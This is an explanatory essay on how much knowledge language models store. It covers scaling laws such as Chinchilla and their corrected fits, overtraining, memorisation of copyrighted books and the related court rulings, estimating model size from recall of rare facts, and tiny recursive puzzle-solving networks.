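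Finzi and colleagues saw the change from one kind of learner to the other in an experiment with rule 54. Some networks predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while others first wrote out intermediate rows. With little compute, direct prediction worked better, and the estimated structure rose as compute increased. Past a certain amount of compute, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better and the estimated structure dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the simple rule and had enough compute to apply it repeatedly. Finzi and colleagues expect such a change to be rare with natural data, where no simulation is feasible with the available compute.

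The number of bits a machine needs to store depends partly on how much it can compute when it acts. At one extreme, a lookup table stores finished answers instead of computing them. A program can learn chess through self-play because the rules determine who has won, which lets it test its own moves. But even with unlimited computing power, it can't learn facts that don't follow from those rules, such as the capital of France.

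### A four-year-old's eyes and a model's text

The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that text is too thin a source for learning how the world works, and compares a language model's training text with what a small child sees. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, reproduces an early version of the sum. Leaving out a stray factor of 0.75 words per token, it runs:

Text: 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes.

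Child: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million optic nerve fibres × 10 bytes a second ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

The ratio of the child's data to the text is 58, and LeCun gives it as 50. *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (The Next Web, 2026) reports a version with a larger figure for the text, 10¹⁴ bytes, and about the same amount for the child, which corresponds to one byte a second per fibre instead of ten. The ratio in that version is about 1.

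Other ways of counting change the total much more. Common estimates that the optic nerves carry 1 to 10 million bits a second give 7 to 72 terabytes over the four years. Counting only the ten bits a second that people express in their behaviour gives 72 megabytes.

Video is also highly redundant. By LeCun's early figures, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in 72 gigabytes. LeCun replies that self-supervised learning, which predicts one part of the data from another, needs redundancy. He is right, since data with no redundancy are noise, but the number of bytes does not measure how much the redundancy teaches. Much of the rest of a video is detail that nobody could predict, such as the exact flutter of leaves. LeCun's own proposed learning method, JEPA, deliberately discards such detail and predicts only an abstract summary of the scene, which implies that many of the bytes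 are not worth learning.

People born blind are stronger evidence against the comparison. They learn to talk, reason and work without any of the visual data in LeCun's calculation. A commenter on the online essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that anyone who plots human sensory data against model training data should put blind and deafblind people on the same chart. Their abilities show that general intelligence does not require a petabyte of visual data, but text alone may still not be enough, because blind children still touch things, move about and act on the world.

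Counting words reverses the result. Frank (2023) puts a soft upper limit on the language a child hears at about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five and about 200 million by age twenty. *AI Learning Efficiency* makes a deliberately high estimate of 100 words a minute, twelve hours a day for four years, and still gets only 105 million. At three-quarters of a word per token, Frank's figure for a five-year-old is about 80 million tokens, and a model trained on 15 trillion tokens has read nearly 190,000 times as many. Children clearly need far less language than current models get, but this count leaves out what they perceive along with the words, such as seeing a dog while someone says "dog".

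A fair comparison would include every source of data on both sides, such as hearing and touch for the child, and images and video for any model trained on them. It would measure structural information for a stated computing budget instead of raw bytes, and allow for what the child inherits, since a newborn's brain is not randomly initialised. It would also compare similar abilities, because a four-year-old can dress a doll but cannot write a contract. The most direct test would be to train the same network on recordings of what children see and hear, with and without the pictures, and measure how much the pictures reduce the number of words it needs.

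## What does the ratio of training tokens to parameters tell us?

People cite the ratio of training tokens to parameters in arguments about how much a model can absorb, how well it will generalise and whether it contains copies of its data, perhaps because the ratio is easy to calculate. The best-known value, 20, answers a narrower question: how large a model a developer should train, and on how much text, with a fixed amount of computation.

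### The cheapest way to lower the loss

To find out, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted the final loss with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the loss is in nats per token. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, so it estimates the entropy of the text itself. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited model, and the third is the extra loss from having limited data. Their constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

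Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The total cost is therefore

C ≈ 6ND.

If a developer makes the model 1 per cent larger and uses 1 per cent less text, the cost stays the same. The model term shrinks by about α per cent and the data term grows by about β per cent. The loss is lowest when these two changes cancel out:

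α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

Because α and β are close, as the budget rises the best N and the best D grow at about the same rate, and the ratio between them stays roughly constant. In one of its other methods, the team read the best sizes directly from the training curves and got 20.2 billion tokens for a model of 1 billion parameters and 21.2 trillion for a model of 1 trillion.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had given very different advice in 2020, recommending that a developer with ten times the computation make the model 5.5 times larger but the training text only 1.8 times longer. Most large models of the next two years were trained on few tokens for their size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, a ratio of 1.7, and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and the same number of training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a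 model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much computation as Gopher had needed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 60.0 per cent for Gopher.

The original constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs by reading the positions and colours of the dots on a published graph. They found that the fitted formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20 and the team's other two methods agreed with 20. The fitting program had averaged the errors when it should have added them up, and this made it stop too early. The same fault produced error bars so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The corrected formula is

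L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

For a model with 70 billion parameters, the refitted scaling law gives an optimum of 18 tokens per parameter. The constants printed in the original paper, which Hoffmann and colleagues also rounded, give about 110, so anyone who copies them gets an answer six times too large.

Even the corrected ratio is uncertain. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refits the runs that used less than 10²¹ operations and gets an exponent of 0.46 for data instead of 0.37. Extended to a model of Chinchilla's size, that fit implies only about 7 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite a study in which better data lowered the best ratio. The ratio is also hard to estimate if every training run has 20 tokens per parameter, because model size and data then rise together and nobody can tell which of them lowered the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter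 Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) examines this problem.

The form of the equation is also questionable, because adding the two terms assumes that a shortage of data raises the loss by the same amount however large the model is. *Skaling* (2026) uses a formula in which the terms interact. On one large set of runs, that formula's error in predicting the loss of larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's.

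### Training far past twenty

According to the formula, a model keeps improving however much text it trains on, although some people read 20 tokens per parameter as the point at which it is full. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the corrected version predicts a loss of 2.16 nats after 160 billion tokens (20 per parameter) and 2.02 after 15 trillion (1,875 per parameter). Each extra token helps less than the one before, and the loss would approach 1.99 with unlimited text.

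Twenty tokens per parameter is also far more text than a model can store. At roughly 3 bits per token, 20 tokens contain 60 bits, while a parameter holds between 2 and 4. If a model had to stop learning once it could no longer store all its training text, it would stop at about one token per parameter.

Developers train on more than 20 tokens per parameter because training is only part of the computation a model requires. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the practice as deliberate overtraining to get a small model that needs few operations to run. Using a model takes about 2N operations per token, since there are no weights to adjust. If users put 100 trillion tokens through a model over its lifetime, a model with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters would need 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twenty times what Chinchilla's training took. A model with 8 billion parameters would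 need 1.6 × 10²⁴. Training the smaller model on 15 trillion tokens takes about a fifth more operations than training Chinchilla did, and the formula predicts a loss only 0.05 nats higher.

The formula comes from runs with much lower ratios, so direct tests matter more. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 12.5 to 400 different tokens per parameter, for up to four passes. They measured each model's loss on the correct answers to a set of test questions, which is lower when the model gives those answers a higher probability. For a standard model with 134 million parameters, the loss fell from 1.04 bits per byte at the lowest ratio to 0.86 after one pass at the highest. Three more passes, which brought the total to 1,600 tokens per parameter, lowered it to 0.84.

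Published models have followed the same trend. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio in models with downloadable weights grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to 2025. By 2025, recent models had about 20 times Chinchilla's ratio. Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's model-by-model record, and those for the V4 models come from DeepSeek (2026).

| Model | Year | Parameters (used per token) | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per parameter used |
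|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion (all) | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7 billion (all) | 2 trillion | 286 | 286 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion (all) | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 1,875 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 15.5 trillion | 16 | 484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 33 trillion | 21 | 673 |
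| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284 billion (13 billion) | 32 trillion | 113 | 2,462 |

The two right-hand columns differ for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from the compute needed for training, which depends on the parameters in use. The comparable figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is therefore its 673 tokens per active parameter. Its ratio of 21 tokens per total parameter is close to 20 by coincidence.

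Small models exceed 20 training tokens per parameter by more than large ones do. Huang and colleagues checked the published figures for 257 models and found a median of about 6,800 tokens per parameter for dense models with fewer than 1 billion parameters. The median was 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion parameters and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. A company that trains a family of models on the same text will produce this pattern automatically, so a higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean that anyone thought the small model could absorb more.

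### More parameters than examples

An older rule holds that a learner needs more examples than parameters. It comes from fitting curves to measurements. A straight line has two parameters, its slope and its height. A line can fit any two points perfectly, so it also fits any errors in the measurements. With a hundred points, the errors mostly cancel out.

In the simplest textbook case, a formula with k adjustable weights is fitted by least squares to n examples whose inputs are independent random numbers. Noise in the examples then adds an average error on new cases of

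σ² × k / (n − k − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. With 1,000 examples, 100 weights add 0.11σ² and 900 weights add 9σ². With 998 weights, the added error is nearly a thousand times the noise itself. Statisticians had good reason to stay well below one parameter per example.

Neural networks do not fit the rule. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained an image-recognition network with 1.6 million parameters on 50,000 small photographs, or about 33 parameters per photograph. It learned every training label and still classified 86 per cent of new photographs correctly, without any of the usual measures against overfitting. When they replaced the labels with random ones, the same network again learned all 50,000 but did no better than guessing on new photographs. The network had enough parameters to memorise the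 entire training set in both cases, so its parameter count did not determine whether it would generalise.

The textbook case shows part of the reason once k exceeds n. Many settings of the weights now fit every example perfectly, and gradient descent that starts from zero finds the one with the smallest weights. The error from noise becomes

σ² × n / (k − n − 1).

With 1,000 examples, 1,100 weights add 10σ² to the error, 2,000 add 1σ², and 10,000 add only 0.11σ², the same as 100 weights. When the number of weights k is near the number of examples n, there is only one way to fit the examples, and it usually needs very large weights to fit all the noise. With far more weights, the network can fit the noise by changing each weight only slightly.

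This is double descent, which Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named in 2019. Morris and colleagues saw it when they varied the amount of text instead of the size of the network. Extra parameters do not always help, because the solution with the smallest weights can miss much of the true pattern. In the textbook case with 10,000 weights, it misses most of the pattern. Large networks do well on photographs and text because those data have regularities that this kind of training tends to find.

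Nearly all language models now have more training tokens than parameters, because text is cheap compared with the cost of running a larger model. This can make the old rule seem to hold for them, but developers can use more parameters than tokens when text is scarce. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on just 200 million tokens, or up to seven parameters per token. Larger models kept predicting new text better, provided that the training pulled the weights towards zero about 30 times as strongly as usual.

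Training on the same text again also helps for a while. Huang and colleagues estimate that, for their 134-million-parameter model, four passes through a dataset were equivalent to one pass through 3.0 to 3.9 times as much fresh text. They cite an experiment in which an ordinary language model trained on 100 million tokens did best after 50 passes, while a diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden words, did best after 500. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit repeated data more than dense models do.

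### Hinton's two comparisons

In a 2014 question-and-answer session, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, noted that the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and that people live for only about 10⁹ seconds, so people have far more parameters than data. Setting that many synapses in a lifetime would require about 10⁵ pieces of information every second. Hinton concluded that people must learn mostly without a teacher, because only the senses supply information that fast.

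The comparison treats each synapse as a free parameter that experience has to set. It also depends on how we measure the amount of data in a second of experience, and a different measure can reverse the result.

| What counts as data | Bits per second | Bits in 10⁹ seconds | Bits per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people remember (Landauer) | 2 | 2 × 10⁹ | 0.00002 |
| What people express in behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 10¹⁰ | 0.0001 |
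| Signals in the optic nerves | 10⁶ to 10⁷ | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ | 10 to 100 |
| Signals from the eyes' light sensors | 10⁹ | 10¹⁸ | 10,000 |

The brain has far more parameters than data by the first two measures, and the reverse is true by the last two. None of these measures is enough to determine how people learn. The argument that a brain needs at least one piece of information per synapse relies on the old rule about examples and parameters, which doesn't hold for large networks. But Hinton's conclusion is still plausible, because rewards and corrections are rare, and a learner that also predicts what it will see and hear has much more to learn from.

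The same numbers might help explain why a brain has so many connections. A developer can train a smaller model on more text, but an animal can't extend its childhood to get more experience. In the Chinchilla formula, when the amount of data (D) is fixed, adding parameters (N) always lowers the loss. If synapses are easier to add than experience, a very low ratio of data to connections could be a good design.

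By 2023 Hinton drew a different lesson from the synapse count. He told *MIT Technology Review* that the brain has 100 trillion connections and a language model has a trillion or fewer, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He suggested that GPT-4's learning algorithm might be better than the brain's.

Language models do seem to pack more testable knowledge into each connection than the brain does. Landauer's estimate of 10⁹ bits, spread over 10¹⁴ synapses, comes to 10⁻⁵ bits per synapse, while Qiu and colleagues found about 1 bit per parameter in efficiently trained language models. Models have grown since Hinton spoke, but his figure for the brain's connections is still about 36 times the 2.8 trillion parameters that NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants* reports for Kimi K3.

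Concluding from this that the algorithm is better requires two assumptions. The first is that knowledge means facts of the kind found in text. A person's synapses also have to control a body and make sense of what it sees, and Landauer's figure leaves most of that out. The second is that efficiency should be measured by the number of connections. People still look far more efficient if we measure how much language each learner needs.

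### Seven hundredths of a bit per token

In disputes over copyright, people use the ratio to argue that a model cannot contain its training data. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each, trained on 15 trillion tokens, has

70 × 10⁹ × 16 ÷ (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.07 bits per token.

A good compressor needs about 3 bits per token, so the model cannot hold all of the text. It could still hold some of it word for word, because 0.07 bits per token is an average. The same number of bits could record 2.5 per cent of the tokens in full and nothing about the rest. At the more realistic capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, the share falls to about 0.6 per cent, which is still 84 billion tokens, or more than a million books the length of *The Great Gatsby*.

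Training devotes more of a model's capacity to passages that appear many times in its text. Recording a 100-token passage takes about 300 bits and saves about 300 bits of surprise each time the passage appears. There is no net gain if it appears once, but if it appears 1,000 times, recording it saves about 300,000 bits. Gradient descent has a similar effect without making this calculation, because each repetition pushes the weights towards the same words. Famous speeches, software licences and popular novels appear many times on the web, in whole or in quotation, while most pages appear once or a few times.

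### Whole books in open models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measures how unevenly models memorise. The researchers tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. They chose half of the 200 at random and the rest deliberately, including popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

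They counted a passage of 50 tokens as memorised if the model had at least one chance in a thousand of producing it exactly. This threshold is stricter than it may sound. At 3 bits per token, the chance of producing 50 particular tokens would be about one in 10⁴⁵, whereas a chance of one in a thousand corresponds to an average of only 0.2 bits per token. As a check, they tested Llama models on books published after the models' training data ended. No passages met the threshold except copyright notices and well-known quotations.

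Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from Books3 qualified as memorised by Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Yet that model had memorised nearly all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and Cooper and colleagues recovered an almost exact copy of the whole Harry Potter book from it. The table shows the share of two books covered by passages that each model had at least a 1 per cent chance of producing.

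| Book | Pythia 12B | Llama 1 65B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 25% | 91% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The two Llama models are especially strong evidence against the argument from averages. Llama 1 65B was trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, which leaves 0.74 bits of its file for each token. Llama 3.1 70B was trained on about 15 trillion, which leaves a tenth as many bits per token. Judging by these averages, the newer model should have memorised less of any given book, but it had memorised far more of Harry Potter. Cooper and colleagues do not establish why, but a larger collection of web text may contain more copies and quotations of a popular book, and developers differ in how thoroughly they remove duplicates.

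Size and ratio do not explain the differences between companies' models either. By the looser threshold of one in a thousand, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 49 per cent of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size, DeepSeek's 67B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, had memorised 4 and 6 per cent. Two hundred books are too few to estimate how much of Books3 any model has memorised, particularly as half were not chosen at random. But they are enough to show that a claim about how much of a particular book a model has memorised requires testing that model on that book.

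### Munich and London

In November 2025, two courts reached apparently opposite conclusions on whether a trained model contains the works it learned from.

In the Munich case, GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court ruled on 11 November that both memorising the lyrics in the model and showing them to users were acts of reproduction under copyright law. An exception that lets companies copy works to analyse them covered preparing the training data but not the memorised lyrics.

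The law blog TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* summarises the court's reasoning. The court concluded that the model contained the lyrics because they were too long and complex, and the output matched them too closely, for coincidence. It did not matter that the lyrics existed only as parameters and were reproduced only with some probability, since German law already treats compressed files as copies. The model could plausibly have stored the lyrics, because a 250-word song takes about 1,000 bits to record, a negligible part of a large model's capacity, and popular lyrics appear on many websites.

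In London, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. On 4 November the High Court ruled that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. In a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025), the judge found that training had altered the model's weights but that the finished model stored none of the works.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the London court did not have to resolve a dispute about storage. According to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion contained its photographs. It argued that the model counted as an infringing copy because making it would have infringed copyright if Stability had trained it in Britain. By the time of the trial, Getty had also dropped its claims about the training because it lacked evidence that any of it had taken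 place in Britain. The Munich court, by contrast, had the reproduced lyrics as evidence.

Neither ruling is final. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, lists the Munich case as pending before a higher court in September 2026 and the London case as under appeal in May.

Stable Diffusion could reproduce some of its training images almost exactly, even though it had only a few bytes of parameters for each of its roughly two billion training images, which seems too few to store copies. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found about a hundred such images by searching among those that appeared most often in the training data. This finding should not be generalized to all image generators.

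## How much of a model's size goes to facts and how much to reasoning?

The capacity a model uses to store arbitrary facts, much like capacity used to memorise a novel, is useful for little else. A model that has learned to add, by contrast, can add numbers it has never seen. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a founding year. A plausible year for a museum or university lies between about 1500 and 2025, so recording one takes about 9 bits. Recording the years for a thousand museums takes about 9,000 bits, because knowing 999 of them barely helps with the last.

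Addition, by contrast, takes far less space to store as a method than as a table of answers. A table of the sums of every pair of numbers with up to ten digits would have 10²⁰ entries and fill about 400 million terabytes. The method children learn at school works for numbers of any length and needs only the result for each pair of digits, with and without a carry. That is 200 cases at about 4.3 bits each, or roughly 110 bytes, plus a short instruction to move on to the next column.

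In practice, facts and reasoning are harder to separate. A doctor examining a rash uses both general rules and thousands of particular links between symptoms and diseases. Reasoning methods also take up space. A system with ten thousand methods has to store a description of each, and a network may store a method far less compactly than a programmer would write it.

Li divides a model's parameters into shares for facts, procedures and language. Nobody has measured those shares, and the same weights may serve all three. The evidence is indirect and comes from how scores on tests of facts and reasoning change with a model's size, training data and release date.

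### More parameters for facts, more data for code

In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) asked whether the best balance of parameters and training text depends on the skill. Like the Chinchilla researchers, they fixed the amount of computation, trained models ranging from small ones on a lot of text to large ones on little, and looked for the one that performed best. They repeated this at nine levels of computation, with models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters. They tested the models on factual questions and programming tasks from 19 datasets, and scored each model by the probability it assigned to the right answer.

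The best model for factual questions was larger and was trained on less text than the model with the lowest overall loss, while the best model for code was smaller and was trained on more.

The training mix could have caused this difference, since about 58 per cent of the documents were rich in facts and only 20 per cent contained code. Roberts and colleagues therefore trained more models, varying the share of factual documents from 22 to 85 per cent and the share of code from 11 to over 80 per cent. Increasing either share raised the best model size for the corresponding skill, presumably because there was more to learn. But when the shares were equal, the best size was still larger for factual questions than for code. The two sizes matched only when the mix had about twice as much code as factual text.

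One would expect this if code contains more reusable structure than facts do. However, code is only a stand-in for reasoning, and programmers also have to remember the names of functions in many libraries. Models seemed to need more parameters for tests that covered many programming languages than for tests of Python alone. Roberts and colleagues had the resources to vary the mix only at the smallest level of computation.

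Measuring the loss on code instead of general web text changed the best model size modestly, by more than 30 per cent at the smallest level of computation and by somewhat over 10 per cent at the largest three. On this evidence, a developer who cared only about code would choose a somewhat smaller model, but not one a hundred times smaller.

### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

If each rare fact takes up space, the number of rare facts a model can recall should indicate its size. In April 2026, Li used this idea to estimate the sizes of models from companies such as OpenAI, which do not publish them.

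Li assembled 1,400 questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, 557 came from the public database Wikidata, 345 were about the work of particular computer scientists, and the rest were mostly handwritten. Li sorted them into seven tiers of 200 by testing six models of increasing size. The smallest had half a billion parameters, and the largest was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belonged to the third tier, for example, if the third model answered it and the second did not. The seventh tier contained questions that none of the six could answer.

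A right answer scored 1, a refusal scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1, with half marks for some partial answers. A model's overall score A was the average across the tiers. Li then fitted a line to the scores of 89 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

A = 0.147 × log₁₀ N + 0.132,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. A model ten times larger scored about 15 percentage points higher. When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, 88 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of three.

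GPT-5.5 scored 71.9 per cent, which gives an estimate of about 9.7 trillion parameters. That is six times the size of the largest model used to fit the line, and one more percentage point would raise the estimate by 17 per cent.

Some of the other results support the idea that models store rare facts in their parameters. Among mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number used for each token, although the latter varied too little for a fair comparison. Extra computation can help a model recall a fact but cannot supply one that it didn't store in training. Letting a model reason at length before it answered added only 2.2 points on average, and nothing on the hardest questions.

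### From 9.7 trillion to 1.5 trillion

The estimate for GPT-5.5 spread quickly online, and two outside researchers reran Li's code. They found that it replaced negative tier scores with zero, although Li had written that it did not. Small models guess wrongly on hard questions more often than large ones, so this raised their scores the most. It made the line relating scores to size too flat, so a small difference in scores produced too large a difference in estimated size.

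They also found problems with 131 of the questions, or 9.4 per cent. Of the 345 questions about computer scientists, 86 used a name that at least two established researchers shared. The answer to another question, about the highest peak in Bangladesh, was outdated.

After both corrections, a tenfold increase in size corresponded to about 28 points instead of 15. The estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90 per cent range of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The table compares the two versions in billions of parameters.

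| Model | Actual size | Original estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B | 235 | 113 | 145 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 589 | 564 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 424 | 760 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,040 | 3,121 | 680 |
| GPT-5.5 | undisclosed | 9,659 | 1,458 |

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 have the same size and design, yet their corrected estimates differ by a third, so the later stages of training must affect the score. One way is by changing how often a model refuses to answer. On Li's fifth tier, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85 per cent of the questions and its predecessor 15 per cent.

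Li accepted the criticism and said that AI agents had produced the paper, code and dataset in about four days. Li then tried other reasonable ways of scoring the answers and fitting the line, which gave estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. A revised version, which no longer penalises wrong answers, gives about 4.7 trillion, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

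The two researchers did not treat their own 1.5 trillion as the true size either. Choosing the scoring rule that best fits the open models does not guarantee accurate sizes for the closed ones. A smaller penalty for wrong answers fitted the open models even better than Li's original rule, but the researchers thought the sizes it gave for the closed models were too low.

### Rare facts and the densing law

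One of Li's findings survived every check. At a fixed size, newer open models recall no more rare facts than older ones.

Li presented this as a refutation of the densing law, which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2024. They define a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters that a model from a reference family would need to get the same test score. Across 29 open models, they found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months.

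Li tested a doubling time of 3.5 months. In the 96 open models used for this test, a tenfold increase in size was worth 13.6 points, so the law predicts that scores at a fixed size should rise by

13.6 × log₁₀ 2 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1.17 points a month.

The measured change between September 2023 and April 2026 was −0.10 points a month, with a 95 per cent range of −0.31 to +0.08. The result was much the same with either version of the scoring, and after adjusting for differences between companies and model families.

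Li's revised version compares this with standard tests, using scores that the developers published.

| Test | Number of models | Change at a fixed size, in points a month |
|---|---|---|
| Li's rare-fact questions | 93 | +0.09 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 10 | +0.03 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 30 | +0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 25 | +0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 30 | +1.99 |

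Scores have risen faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, scores for models of a given size rise by about 24 points a year. Part of this gain may come from newer models writing out long chains of reasoning, which takes more computation per answer but doesn't necessarily reflect more skill per parameter. Developers may also have trained their models on similar questions.

Models may still have room for more rare facts, despite the flat line. Efficiently trained models hold only about 1 bit per parameter, less than the 2 to 4 bits they can store. A fact must appear many times in training before a model stores it reliably, and developers have little commercial reason to repeat obscure facts, such as the founding dates of minor sports clubs. But so far, better architectures and training methods have not given small models the factual recall of large ones.

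The densing law's figures for larger models depend on extrapolation, because Xiao and colleagues measured effective size against a family of very small models they had trained themselves. The law is also based on parameter counts and doesn't account for training. Developers have been training small models on far more text, which raises their scores without making the design more efficient.

A common illustration of the law is that a 7-billion-parameter model of 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model of 2023 on MMLU. That is a tenfold gain in three years, or a doubling every 11 months. Doubling every 3.5 months would have produced a more than thousandfold gain. Xiao and colleagues did not intend the law to cover the recall of rare facts, so Li's result limits its scope but does not refute it elsewhere.

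### The cognitive core

If reasoning compresses and facts do not, a developer might be able to remove most of the facts and keep a small model that reasons well. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, the author of nanoGPT, called such a model a "cognitive core". He imagined a model with a few billion parameters that trades encyclopaedic knowledge for ability, runs on any personal computer, and looks up facts when needed. In an interview later that year, he guessed that a billion parameters might eventually be enough, because today's models use much of their capacity to memorise low-quality web pages.

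Storage alone does not rule out a billion-parameter reasoning core that keeps ordinary common knowledge and leaves out only encyclopaedic facts. At 2 bits per parameter, everything Landauer thought an adult remembers would take up half of the model, and the meanings of an adult's vocabulary would take up less than 1 per cent. But nobody knows whether training can find such a set of weights, or whether models learn to reason partly by absorbing a great many examples that they then need to keep.

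Several results from 2025 and 2026 seem to support a small core, but they do so only if the ability is in the small part itself, not in a large model that the small part adjusts.

### Puzzle networks with a few million parameters

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, trained networks from scratch to solve puzzles. The design, called the Tiny Recursive Model, has only two layers, which it uses repeatedly. It keeps a current answer and a separate set of intermediate results. In each of up to 16 rounds, the network updates the intermediate results several times and then uses them to improve the answer.

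A network with 5 million parameters, applied repeatedly to each puzzle, was trained on 1,000 very hard Sudokus, each shuffled in 1,000 ways. It solved 87 per cent of 423,000 new ones. An ordinary network with 27 million parameters that had to answer in one pass solved none. Making the repeated network deeper reduced its score to 80 per cent, apparently because the larger network overfitted such a small set of puzzles.

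Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, raised the Sudoku score to 92 per cent with a simpler design of the same size. With their weights unchanged, the trained networks solved 85 per cent of the puzzles after 8 rounds of computation, 91 per cent after 16 and 97 per cent after 64. The stored information was the same in every test, so the improvement came entirely from applying the same procedure for longer.

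These networks contain the ability to solve Sudokus, since they learned it without help from a larger model. But the ability is narrow, as the variant that did best on Sudoku solved no mazes even when Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it on them. A programmer can write a complete Sudoku solver in about a kilobyte, so 5 million parameters is a lot of space for this procedure.

The same approach drew more attention for its results on ARC-AGI, a benchmark meant to test general reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a hidden rule that turns one coloured grid into another, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. A network with 7 million parameters solved 45 per cent of the puzzles in the first version of the benchmark and 8 per cent in the harder second version, beating several large language models of the time. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists the work as winner of the 2025 paper award.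 Glass and Swoboda's group has since reached 50 per cent on the first version and 8.3 per cent on the second, though the best large models now score far higher.

The figure of 7 million leaves out a large store of information about individual puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau made about 1,000 rotated, shifted or recoloured versions of each puzzle and gave every version its own label, consisting of 512 trainable numbers. For the 960 puzzles used with the first benchmark, that comes to

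960 × 1,000 × 512 ≈ 490 million numbers,

about seventy times as many as the network has. Training on the worked examples of the test puzzles, though not on their answers, sets the labels for those puzzles too.

In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found that a released version of the network solved 40 per cent of 400 puzzles with the correct labels and none with blank or random ones. They suggest that a label may work like a key that selects a program for one puzzle, which the small network then runs. They have not confirmed this by looking inside the network, but the result shows that the network cannot solve a new puzzle from the grids alone and first needs more training to create a label.

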